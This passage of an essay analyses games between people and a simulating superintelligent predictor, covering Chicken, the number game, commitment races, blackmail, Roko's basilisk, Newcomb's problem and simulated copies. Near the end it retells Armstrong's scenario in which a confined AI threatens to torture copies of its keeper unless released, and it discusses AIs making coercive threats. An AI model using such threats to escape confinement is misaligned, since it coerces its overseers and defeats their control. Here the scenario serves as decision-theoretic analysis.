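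Neyman and Spencer also report that an opponent with unlimited memory wins nearly every round once the game is much longer than *k* log *k* rounds, which is about 10,000 for 1,000 states. They mention a conjecture that the person keeps roughly even odds in much shorter games. This agrees with the value of a secret bit. Specifying an automaton with 1,000 states takes about 21,000 bits, so a person who drew theirs at random has a secret of at most that length, worth at most about 10,500 escapes.

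### What enhancement adds

The most useful improvement may be a larger memory, because it removes the need for a generator. Someone who can remember 1,000 coin tosses can play 1,000 rounds with an even chance in each, and no computing power or mathematical discovery will help the predictor. Collecting the tosses takes 83 minutes at five seconds each. A memory of 125 megabytes, filled by a fast quantum device, would last almost 32 years at one round per second. An ordinary person could write the tosses on paper, but the predictor might find the paper, whereas it would need another scan to read them from an enhanced human's memory.

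A person who can't remember that much could split a smaller secret into two parts. They might use 128 bits directly in the 128 rounds that matter most, and another 128 to seed a generator for the rest. Even if the predictor breaks the generator, the person still has an even chance in the important rounds. The two parts have to come from different tosses, because if the person used the same bits for both, their choices in the important rounds would reveal the generator's seed.

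Using a generator in one's head takes discipline. An occasional arithmetic slip may do no harm, since a wrong answer can be as hard to guess as a right one. But if the person loses their place and accidentally restarts the sequence, a predictor with a record of earlier rounds will recognize the opening and predict each choice until the repetition ends. Skipping a fifth "left" in a row because it feels wrong is also dangerous, since the copy shares that feeling. An enhanced human who simply carries out the rule avoids both mistakes.

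Better thinking doesn't help the person make the secret, which still has to come from a coin or a quantum device. Suppose the person made up a number instead, and the simulation was run a great many times under slightly different conditions. If those runs produced only 1,000 different numbers, all about equally often, the secret would contain about 10 bits. That is enough for at most five escapes, and the predictor could try all 1,000 possibilities with very little computing power.

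### Watching the coins

The predictor may find it easier to watch the person make the secret than to break a secure generator. Making the secret with 128 coin tosses, at five seconds per toss, takes about 11 minutes. A person with a secure generator therefore needs about 11 minutes of privacy once, instead of a hidden toss before every round. That may be easier to arrange, but if the predictor watches the tosses, the person will lose every round that follows.

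If the person tosses a new coin for each round and a camera records half the tosses, the other half still protect them. But recording half of a 128-bit secret can expose all of it, because only 64 bits remain unknown. The predictor that tests 10^18 secrets per second can try all the possibilities for those bits in about 18 seconds, after seeing a few dozen more rounds to tell them apart. A person who suspects a camera should therefore toss many more coins than they need.

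The person can also combine secrets from separate sources. Suppose they toss a coin 128 times and list the results, and a friend does the same in a different building. The person then makes a third list, writing "left" where the two results agree and "right" where they differ. If the predictor has seen only one of the original lists, every possible third list is still equally likely. To work out the third list, it has to learn both originals, though it could learn the friend's by overhearing them pass it on.

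Another scan would reveal any secret the person had made by tossing coins, so they would have to toss new ones. If the predictor scans them every night but leaves them alone for 11 minutes each morning, they have enough time to make a secret for the day. If it can scan them continuously, or read each choice from their brain before it has to post the guard, they can't keep a secret long enough to use it.

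## Games in which foresight weakens the stronger player

In the two-door game, whatever helps the predictor hurts the person, but in most dealings the two sides share some interests. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and a buyer and a seller may both lose if they can't agree on a price. In games like these, a predictor that knows exactly what the person will do may have no good option except to give way.

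### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. As *Modal Chicken* notes, a driver who expects the other to go straight does best to swerve, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma who expects betrayal does best to betray. The political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), asks what happens when one player is all-knowing. With 4 for a player's best outcome and 1 for the worst, and the person's rank first, the game looks like this:

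| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the predictor foresees that the person will go straight, it can get 2 by swerving or 1 by going straight, so it swerves and the person gets 4. If it foresees that the person will swerve, it can get 3 by swerving or 4 by going straight, so it goes straight and the person gets 2. A person who knows this goes straight, which leaves the predictor with 2, its second-worst outcome. Brams calls this result the paradox of omniscience. The predictor could have secured at least 2 by swerving, without any simulation.

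This works only if the person knows about the predictor's foresight. Someone who thinks they face an ordinary driver has good reason to swerve, and a predictor that foresees this goes straight and wins. Foresight therefore helps in Chicken as long as it stays secret, and the person may have trouble discovering it. In *Superior Beings*, a book about games between humans and a godlike opponent, Brams (2007) argues that in many games the human can't tell whether the opponent is superior, because it does no better than an ordinary player would. In Chicken, a predictor that swerves because it foresaw the person's choice looks the same as an ordinary driver who swerves out of fear.

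In Chicken, the person also needs the predictor to be right, whereas in the two-door game they benefit from its errors. If they go straight and the predictor wrongly expects them to swerve, the crash can kill them. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing face −1, both swerving 0 and a crash −100, and the predictor has accuracy *a*. Going straight is worth *a* − 100(1 − *a*) to the person on average. Swerving is worth −*a*, because they lose face whenever the predictor foresees it. Going straight is better only if *a* is above about 98 percent.

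Finally, the predictor has to fear the crash. Gizmodo's *Why an Omniscient Foe Will Always Lose a Game of Chicken* remarks that knowing everything doesn't make anyone immortal, but a superintelligence with a backup copy elsewhere might come close. If it would rather wreck a car than swerve alone, its two lowest-ranked outcomes change places. Going straight then becomes its better choice whatever the person does, and a person who refuses to swerve will die.

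Chicken isn't the only game with this property, but there are few like it. If each player has two choices and ranks the four outcomes without ties, there are 78 different games. Brams finds that Chicken and five others are vulnerable to the paradox in full, meaning that the person gets their best outcome because the other side is omniscient and they know it. In two more games, the person can force only their second-best outcome, and both sides miss one they would prefer. These ranks fit his description:

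| | Predictor plays fair | Predictor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Person keeps their distance | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the predictor foresees that the person will trust it, its best move is to cheat, which gives the person their worst outcome. The person therefore keeps their distance and gets a payoff of 3, while the predictor gets 2. Both would do better if the person trusted the predictor and it played fair, but a predictor that always chooses its best response to what it foresees can't commit to playing fair.

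### Whether more moves would help

Brams proposed a way out for the omniscient player. In his "theory of moves", the first choices only fix a starting point, and the players then take turns to switch or stay, thinking several steps ahead. Suppose both drivers start by swerving, for 3 each, and the predictor considers switching to going straight. The person would respond by going straight too. The predictor would then swerve to avoid the crash, ending with 2, and the person would stop there with 4. Since switching would lower its payoff from 3 to 2, the predictor stays. The person reasons in the same way, so both keep their 3.

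This chain of moves requires the players to crash and then withdraw from the crash, which two drivers can't do. It makes sense for a slow conflict in which both sides can still pull back after things have turned bad. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have been such a conflict. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) reports that many analysts have read it as a game of Chicken, though Brams has argued that another game fits it better. Brams also found a second paradox, in six games where the extra moves don't remove the omniscient player's disadvantage.

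In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) disagrees with Brams and argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player picks a strategy. He concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others. His example of an asset is the paradox of altruism, in which players who each try to do what is best for the other leave everyone worse off. If two friends each book the holiday the other would enjoy, both may end up on the wrong one, but a friend who knew what the other was about to book would avoid the mistake. Jordan's conclusion fits the contest between a person and a predictor better than Brams's does, unless the predictor can take back its move.

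### Writing down nine

The number game, in which each side writes a whole number from 0 to 10 and is paid that many dollars only if the two add up to 10 or less, has the same structure as Chicken. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, took it from a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev. For each number that the person might write, the predictor has a best reply:

| Person writes | Predictor's best reply | Person receives | Predictor receives |
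|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | All are equally good | $10 or $0 | $0 |

The person should write 9. If they wrote 10, the predictor would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0, which the person would need in order to collect. If the person writes 9, the predictor gains a dollar by writing 1.

The human in Soares and Fallenstein's game doesn't know how the superintelligence works and has only heard that it predicts very well. Soares and Fallenstein call the result uncomfortable, because the superintelligence's better predictions leave it with the worse deal. Similarly, in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the person has more computing power than the predictor, and this costs them $999,000.

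Writing 9 can pay off even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose a predictor that fails to foresee the 9 expects a 5 and writes 5 itself, so nobody gets paid. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, writing 9 earns the person 9*a* dollars on average, which beats a safe 5 whenever *a* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. The person can therefore risk writing 9 with a far less reliable predictor than they would need in Chicken, because a failed deal costs them only $5.

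Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* disagreed about whether the human in this game is also a predictor. One argued that the human foresees the agent's reply perfectly, so the two are equals and it is natural that the one that only reacts loses. The reply was that the human knows only one general fact, that the agent will foresee their number and adapt to it, and that they would be much worse at predicting an agent with poor foresight. Knowing this fact doesn't take great intelligence, just as it doesn't take great intelligence to know that a calculator will give the right answer.

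Another reader observed that a rock on the gas pedal wins at Chicken against any intelligent opponent. Others objected that a rock has no preferences and can't win anything, but a human with slow reactions, poor judgement or a tendency to panic has the same advantage. The advantage comes from being visibly unable to give way. Game theorists have long known that people can gain by openly removing their own options. Usually they have to prove they have done so, for example by burning a bridge behind them. A simulated person needs no separate proof, because the predictor can already see a sincere decision to write 9.

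### A predictor that won't reward stubbornness

The argument for writing 9 assumes that the predictor always makes its best reply to what it foresees. It could instead adopt a policy, such as writing 5 whatever the person does. A person who knows this will write 5 too, since a higher number would earn nothing. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) make the same assumption about best replies in their work on simulation, and acknowledge that it limits their results.

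When the policy fails to change the person's mind, the predictor gets nothing instead of the dollar it could have had by writing 1. Suppose a share *s* of the people who would otherwise write 9 will write 5 because of the policy. The predictor then averages 5*s* dollars with the policy and $1 without it, so it gains from the policy if more than one in five of these people switch to 5.

A person can respond only to a policy they know about. Otherwise they write 9 as before, and both sides leave with nothing. They don't need to simulate the predictor, since a general understanding of it is enough, as it was for working out that a 9 would succeed. But they need a reason to believe that the predictor will stick to the policy when it foresees a 9 and could still earn a dollar by giving in. If the predictor only announces its policy, the person may suspect a bluff. A public record of past games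 in which it accepted getting nothing would be more convincing, as would a look at its program.

Enhancement can work against the person here. An ordinary human who can't understand the predictor's program has an honest excuse for ignoring its policy, and the predictor foresees this too. An enhanced human who can verify that the predictor will refuse no longer has that excuse, and does best to accept $5. They would have done better not to look at the program, but only if the predictor made an exception for people who don't look. If it makes no exceptions, not looking costs them $5.

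One reader suggested that the predictor in the number game should turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. It would then collect $9 against anyone who knew this and cared about money, leaving them $1, but it would collect nothing against a person just as determined to write 9. Another reader pointed out that the predictor might simply dislike rewarding greed. If that dislike outweighs a dollar, refusing the dollar is its best reply, even without a special policy. But then the dollar amounts no longer describe its preferences, so the two sides are playing a different game.

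The predictor can also be less severe. When it foresees a number *m* above 5, it can write 10 − *m* with a probability slightly below 5/*m*, and otherwise write 5. Someone who writes 9 then gets paid slightly less than five times in nine, for an average just under $5, so they gain nothing by asking for more than half. This version costs the predictor less when people ignore it, and it raises the predictor's earnings once more than one person in ten responds. It also leaves more room for honest disagreement, because someone who sincerely believes 6 is their fair share still gets a deal about five times in six.

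### Commitment races

Each side in the number game wants to be the one that won't budge. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes where this can lead for what it calls consequentialists, agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face their present options. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for them. When two of them meet, the first to commit can largely control the other, so both have reason to commit as early as they can. In Chicken, committing first means throwing the steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does.

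Committing "first" means committing early enough that the other side learns of it before making its own commitment. Suppose the predictor fixed its policy a year ago, and the person, knowing nothing about it, decides this morning to write 9. The policy is older, but it didn't come first in this sense because it couldn't influence the person's choice. Simulating the person is also a way of learning about them, so a predictor that does this before choosing its policy becomes the follower. It would do better to settle its policy before running the simulation.

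An agent in a hurry may commit before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat. Two agents may also each commit without knowing that the other has, like drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

In Kokotajlo's own example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for fair division. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

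Suppose two sides, A and B, must divide $10, and B can't receive more than $5. The Nash rule gives each side $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the money in proportion to the most each side could receive, $10 for A and $5 for B, so A gets about $6.67 and B about $3.33. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B on the Nash rule, their demands add up to about $11.67. Neither side is greedy by its own standard, but $10 can't cover both demands, and both sides have committed themselves to fight.

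One objection is that agents clever enough to build such commitments would also foresee the danger. Kokotajlo replies that each agent gains individually from committing early, so it may bind itself before it is wise enough to see the danger. He adds that even AI systems wiser than people might make mistakes nobody has anticipated. Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles. He answers that machines could bind themselves far more firmly than people can, by changing their own code, and that some might have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

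The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent can resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before it simulates the other side. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster. The softer policy in the number game has a similar effect.

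Commitments can also end a race if each side's commitment depends on the other's. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of an AI that will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other has committed to the same rule, but also warns that powerful AIs might use credible commitments to lock in incompatible demands. Conditional commitments like the one in the example require each side to be able to check the other's. Between a person and a predictor, only the predictor can do this. It can read the person's intentions in the simulation, but the person has to trust what the predictor chooses to show them.

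### When a costly simulation helps both players

When distrust is the obstacle to a deal, being easy to predict helps the person, who doesn't need to appear stubborn. In the 2023 trust game, a saver could pay $7,000 to simulate an AI assistant before handing over her money. The same game can describe a predictor deciding whether to lend $100,000 to a person. If the person is honest, the loan earns a $50,000 profit, which they split equally. If not, the person disappears with all $150,000. Without simulation, the predictor expects theft and doesn't lend.

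When the predictor can simulate the person, there is an equilibrium in which the person steals with a small probability *d*. In thousands of dollars, the predictor earns an average of 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* by lending blindly, and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 by simulating first and lending only to an honest borrower. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so the person steals 7 percent of the time. Honesty earns the person 25, and attempted theft earns an average of 150 times the chance that the predictor lends blindly. These are equal when that chance is one in six, so the predictor simulates five times in six. These rates produce the average gains of $16,250 for the lender and $25,000 for the borrower.

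If simulating costs *c* thousand dollars, the same calculation gives a theft rate of *c* percent and an average gain for the predictor of 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars. A cheaper simulation makes the person steal less often, but the predictor still simulates five times in six, because that rate depends only on the person's payoffs. As long as the fee is below $20,000, the predictor benefits and the person's average stays at $25,000.

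Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version. It covers games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could move first, with a definite action that the other saw. In nearly all such games, simulation creates an equilibrium that leaves both better off, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In some other games, one player would get an unfair deal without simulation, the other would get one if simulation were constant, and either can walk away. Both may then benefit only when the reduction is neither zero nor too large.

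Cheap foresight can also hurt its owner, even when using it is voluntary. The paper shows this with a small game, here with the person's payoff first:

| | Predictor plays up | Predictor plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays left | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Person plays right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the person whatever the predictor does. The predictor knows this, so it plays down and gets 2, while the person gets 1. If the predictor foresees the person's choice, the person can play right instead. The predictor's best reply is then up, which gives the person 2 and the predictor 1. When simulation is free, this outcome, which is worse for the predictor, becomes a second equilibrium. When someone pays the predictor to simulate, the original equilibrium disappears.

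In Chicken, a subsidy for simulation likewise leaves only the equilibrium in which the predictor swerves. It removes the one in which the person always swerves and the one in which both drivers randomize.

A predictor in this position might want to discard its simulation, but that helps only if the person believes it has done so. People have no obvious way to check that a superintelligence has forgotten something. In the trust game, by contrast, the predictor needs to know that the borrower will behave like the one it simulated. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a simulated party might supply a false copy or change afterwards. A person who wants the loan therefore benefits from an accurate, recent scan.

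### Refusing threats

Threats bring together the stubborn driver and the borrower who wants to be understood. Suppose the predictor can gain 10 if the person gives in to a demand, and would have to spend 1 to punish a refusal. The case for refusing has three steps:

1. The predictor makes a threat only if it expects to profit from it.
2. The threat is profitable only if the person is likely enough to give in.
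3. The predictor can foresee whether they will.

So a person who reliably refuses will not face the threat. If the person gives in with probability *y*, the predictor's average payoff from threatening is 10*y* − (1 − *y*) = 11*y* − 1, which is positive when *y* is above 1/11, about 9 percent.

In this game, foresight protects people who would refuse, because a blackmailer with good simulations can leave them alone and avoid the loss from punishing them. A blackmailer who can't tell people apart will threaten everyone as soon as more than one in eleven would give in, and will then punish those who refuse.

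Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a human researcher blackmails an AI system that trades stocks. The researcher can predict the system perfectly from its code and has built a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the system is going to pay. Under causal decision theory, the system pays once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the system had a policy of refusing, the researcher would not release it.

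The case is harder if the researcher already has the system's original code and the system can modify itself before the researcher decides. The system could make itself refuse to pay, but if it reasons causally, it treats the researcher's prediction, which comes from the old code, as beyond its control. If it is sure that the prediction will be "pays", it expects the blackmail in any case, and would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend $49 million to avoid becoming a system that refuses.

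The person's scan resembles the stolen code. If the person resolves after the scan to refuse, a detailed simulation that receives the same inputs will do the same, and the predictor will see it. The resolution therefore isn't too late, as long as it comes from reasoning that the simulation shares. If the person gives up because they think it is too late, the simulation will give up too.

The same firmness protects against demands that involve no threat. In a third case, the system believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because a system that receives the demand and pays can conclude that there is no scandal. But paying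 doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

### How reliable the refuser has to be

Human resolve is weak, and someone who refuses nine times in ten is still worth threatening, since a 10 percent chance of giving in is above the threshold of 1 in 11. A predictor that can foresee individual decisions can exploit even someone who would give in on only one day in fifty. That rate is well below the threshold, but the predictor can wait for that day, make its threat then and collect 10 without risk. It can also search for a threat that will work. If each of 100 different threats had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent. Against such a predictor, the person has to refuse every version of the threat every day.

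An enhanced human might manage this by editing out the fear or fatigue that makes people give in, though the edit helps less if they can also undo it. Permanent commitments are also dangerous. When Kokotajlo first learned of the idea, he resolved always to act on the policy he would have chosen before learning anything about his situation. Years later he was glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to it.

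A superintelligence may also lose very little by punishing someone. If it loses 0.01 instead of 1, the threat is worth making once the chance that the person gives in exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If it loses nothing, any chance is enough. A predictor could avoid the loss by bluffing, but someone who refuses a bluff isn't harmed. Refusal also can't discourage a predictor that would gain from the harmful act anyway. For example, a predictor that wants the land under someone's house, and offers to spare the house in return for a favor, may be proposing a real bargain. A person who treats every such offer as a threat will lose some houses they could have kept. To tell a bargain from a threat, they have to know what the predictor would do if it knew they would never agree, and possibly only the predictor knows that.

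The first step of the argument fails if the predictor cares about an audience. Suppose 100 other people are watching, and punishing one refuser makes each of them one percentage point more likely to give in. The predictor then gains 10 on average from the punishment and loses 1 by carrying it out. The refuser is best protected if the audience would refuse as well, because the punishment then frightens nobody into giving in.

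It also fails if the predictor committed to punishing refusals before it looked at anyone. Such a predictor loses something with every refusal and gains only from those who give in, so the rule is worth adopting only if it expects more than one target in eleven to give in. But once it has adopted the rule, a person who refuses is punished, however clearly the predictor foresaw the refusal. The same thing happens in a game of chicken when both drivers throw away their steering wheels and collide. Refusing is still the better policy for people who expect the predictor to look first and decide afterwards.

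### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The punishment is meant to give people a reason to help now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's cofounder, thought the idea might do harm and banned discussion of it there for five years. Some readers reportedly panicked, though later accounts dismissed those reports as exaggerated.

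This threatener is in a weaker position than the predictor in the blackmail cases because it doesn't exist when its targets choose whether to help. By the time it could punish them, they have already chosen, so punishment would use resources and change nothing. The threat can work only on people who help because they foresee that the superintelligence will carry it out. The number game's rule against rewarding stubbornness also had to be foreseen to work. Nobody can inspect a mind that hasn't been built, so people today would behave the same whether or not it was going to punish them, and it might as well not punish them.

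People who take the basilisk seriously answer that a general understanding may be enough, as it was for writing 9. But the person who writes 9 relies on the predictor to do what benefits it at that moment, while the basilisk's target would have to rely on the basilisk to do something that no longer benefits it. Defenders also say that punishment might use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight influence on people would justify it. That reduces how much influence is needed, but it doesn't establish a connection between what the machine will do and what people do now.

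Critics add that there could be many superintelligences with conflicting demands, and one might punish people for helping another. Defenders reply that the best-known demand is more likely than its opposite, so the dangers don't cancel out exactly. That may be true, but nobody can estimate the difference well enough to act on it.

The simplest response is to ignore the threat, which removes the only reason to make it. Some versions instead threaten a simulated copy of the person, which raises the separate question of whether the person could be that copy. The basilisk can't exploit weak resolve in people living now, because it can't try a hundred versions of its demand on them before they choose or wait for a day when they would give in.

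## When the person may be the simulation

A detailed simulation of someone choosing between two doors has that person's memories and sees the same doors. It believes it is human, because the person does. If the simulation is conscious, the person can't tell from the inside whether they are the human or the simulation.

Whether a program can have experiences is disputed. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so the right program would be conscious on any hardware. The argument in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001) needs only a weaker assumption, that reproducing the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps neuron by neuron, would produce experiences. Bostrom describes this assumption as widely accepted.

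### A choice that may fill the box

There may be a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem that doesn't require the future to affect the past. Aaronson, in the 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, found it independently. The predictor is almost always right about a choice that many people find hard. Both argue that the only plausible way to do this is to run a copy of each player through the decision first. A player might be that copy. If so, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and the player's choice determines whether it puts in the million.

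Let *c* be the player's confidence that they are the copy. Taking one box gains the original $1,000,000 if the player is the copy, and costs $1,000 if the player is the original. One box is therefore better when

*c* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *c*) × 1,000,

which is true whenever *c* is above 1 in 1,001. Even a player who sees only a 1 percent chance of being the copy gains about $9,000 on average by taking one box.

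Nozick argued for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see inside them and would always advise it. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, because the predictor might have simulated the player alone. A friend who is there and understands the situation would advise taking one box.

The copy never spends any money, so the calculation assumes that it cares how much the original gets. Neal suggests that the copy might feel sympathy for the original, or that the player might have planned to give the money to charity. A completely selfish player gains nothing from either choice if they are the copy, and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes if they are the original. So they take both, their copy does the same, and they leave with $1,000. But a player with an even chance of being the copy should take one box if they value a dollar for the original more than a tenth of a cent for themselves.

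One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor has to foresee only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that a player can base the choice on anything. In his example, someone counts the letters in a few childhood memories and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that could foresee this would have to know the memories, and could presumably predict everything else about the player too. Another reader doubted that people can base a decision on any part of their experience they like, since their computing power is limited. Most players also don't choose by counting letters. Many will have told someone what they think of Newcomb's problem, and the predictor could find that out.

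The first reader also noticed that Aaronson's solution could stop working if it became well known. The predictor would then only need to check whether a player knew the solution and accepted it. It could fill the box without running a copy, and without a copy the player would again have a reason to take both boxes.

These objections lower *c*, but they would have to lower it a long way to make taking both boxes the better choice. If the player thinks the predictor ran a conscious copy with probability *s*, and splits that probability evenly between being the copy and being the original, then *c* is *s*/2. Taking one box is still better as long as *s* is above about 1 in 500.

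A player might instead be certain that programs can't be conscious, conclude from their own experiences that they must be the original, and take both boxes. A faithful copy would reason the same way and make the same choice, whether or not it felt anything, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. Even if the player were right about consciousness, they would get $999,000 less than someone who takes one box.

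### Trying to notice the simulation

In the two-door game, the person gains nothing just by suspecting that they are the copy. If the copy goes left, the predictor guards the left door, and the original, who reasons the same way, goes left too. To escape, the original has to choose a different door from the copy. The person could try going left if they notice that they are the copy and right otherwise.

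Let *d* be the probability that the copy notices. If it does, it goes left, the guard goes to the left door, and the original leaves by the right door. If it doesn't, the copy and the original both go right, and the guard catches the original. The person escapes with probability *d*, so the plan is better than a coin toss only when *d* is above one half.

The original might also wrongly conclude that they are the copy. If this happens with probability *e*, independently of whether the copy notices, the person escapes with probability *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*. With *d* at 80 percent and *e* at 10 percent, that is 74 percent. But if the original is as likely as the copy to become suspicious, the chance of escape can't exceed one half. The person therefore needs a sign that appears in the simulation but rarely in reality. The predictor can exploit this by making the lights flicker in the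 real hallway, so that the original mistakes the flicker for a simulation fault and goes left.

*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* mentions experiments physicists have proposed to test whether our universe is a simulation. Someone about to choose a door needs a quicker test. Before the scan, a friend could multiply two very large prime numbers and tell the person only the result. After the scan, the friend whispers the two primes, and the person, if enhanced, can check them by multiplying them mentally. Unless the predictor has overheard the whisper, scanned the friend or found a way to factor the number, it doesn't know which primes the simulated friend should whisper. The copy therefore hears the wrong numbers, or none, and concludes that it is simulated.

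A careful predictor can get around this because it controls everything the copy perceives and can also change what the copy thinks. Bostrom points out that a powerful simulator could track people's beliefs and fill in fine details only when someone was about to look. If someone still noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit their brain or rewind a few seconds and rerun the scene. In the two-door game, a copy that has forgotten its discovery takes the right-hand door, as the original will, so the predictor guards that door.

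The predictor can also defeat the plan without editing the copy, by reading its reasoning as well as its choice. It will then see that the copy went left because it noticed the simulation. The original won't notice one and will go right, so the guard goes there, and the person's chance of escape falls from *d* to zero. If the predictor reads the reasoning with probability *r*, the person escapes with probability (1 − *r*)*d*. With *d* at 80 percent, the plan is worse than a coin toss once *r* is above 37.5 percent. The friend could have whispered the result of a coin toss instead of the two primes. That would give the person only an even chance of escape, but the chance would stay the same if the predictor read the copy's reasoning.

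Adding a random choice to the plan can help when copies rarely notice. Suppose the predictor runs a million copies and guards the door that most of them take. One copy in five notices and goes left. The others, like the original, choose at random, with a 60 percent chance of going right. Of every 1,000 copies, 200 notice and go left, 320 go left by chance and 480 go right. Most copies go left, so the predictor guards the left door and the original escapes 60 percent of the time. But if the person has overestimated how often copies notice, most copies may go right, and the chance of escape falls to 40 percent. The scheme also fails if the predictor ignores the copies that noticed.

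In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent plan is to take one box if you notice that you are being simulated and both boxes otherwise. If the original never mistakes reality for a simulation, this plan pays $1,000 + $1,000,000 × *d* on average, where *d* is the probability that the copy notices. It pays more than always taking one box only if *d* is above 99.9 percent.

### Threats against copies

The predictor can also use the person's uncertainty about whether they are simulated to coerce them. *The Hour I First Believed* retells a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a confined AI threatens to torture a million conscious copies of its keeper unless the keeper lets it out. The keeper says they don't care about copies. The AI replies that it created the copies five minutes ago and that they are all hearing this same message. It then asks how likely it is that the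 keeper is the original.

Let *C* be what the original would lose by giving in and *H* the harm a copy would suffer for refusing. If there are *n* copies and the keeper is equally likely to be any of them or the original, giving in is better when *nH* is greater than *C*. With one copy, the harm has to be greater than the loss, but with a million copies it only has to be more than a millionth of the loss. A blackmailer can therefore make up for a milder threat by running more copies.

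Reliably refusing protects a keeper here, as it does in ordinary blackmail, because the AI would see the first copy refuse. But refusing may be much harder for someone who really believes they are almost certainly a copy.

### What to believe about the copies

The usual reason for treating the copies and the original as equally likely comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. He argues that if someone knows that several people are in states that feel exactly the same from the inside, they should think themselves equally likely to be any of them.

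Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. In one version, they wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10 percent chance. In another version, the researchers wake both men whatever the coin does. Let *a* be Al's confidence there that he is Al. If he then learns that only one man has stayed awake, chosen by the coin as before, the probability he should give heads is

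0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This equals 10 percent only if *a* is one half, so Elga concludes that Al should be equally confident that he is Al and that he is the duplicate.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that Elga's argument is circular. If Al starts out 90 percent sure that he is Al, waking should raise his confidence in heads from 10 to 50 percent. It should stay at 10 percent only if he already considers the two identities equally likely. The three authors still find equal confidence reasonable when nothing favors either identity, but deny that Elga has proved it.

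Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that someone who doesn't know who they are faces Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't justify precise odds. Weatherson would allow a range, such as 20 to 80 percent for each identity, which favors neither. With a single copy, giving in is better throughout that range if the harm is more than four times the loss, and refusing is better throughout if the harm is less than a quarter of the loss. Between those limits, the range doesn't settle which choice is better. The range does settle Newcomb's problem, because even 20 percent is far above 1 in 1,001.

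Elga's argument also starts from the assumption that the copies exist, whereas the keeper has only the AI's word for it. How much weight the number of copies should then carry depends on a dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Some philosophers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. Others, including Neal, say 1/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. The same two ways of reasoning give very different answers about the AI's threat:

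| Copies claimed | Chance of being a copy if the claim is certainly true | If the claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, reasoning as for 1/2 | If the claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, reasoning as for 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1% | 99.99% |

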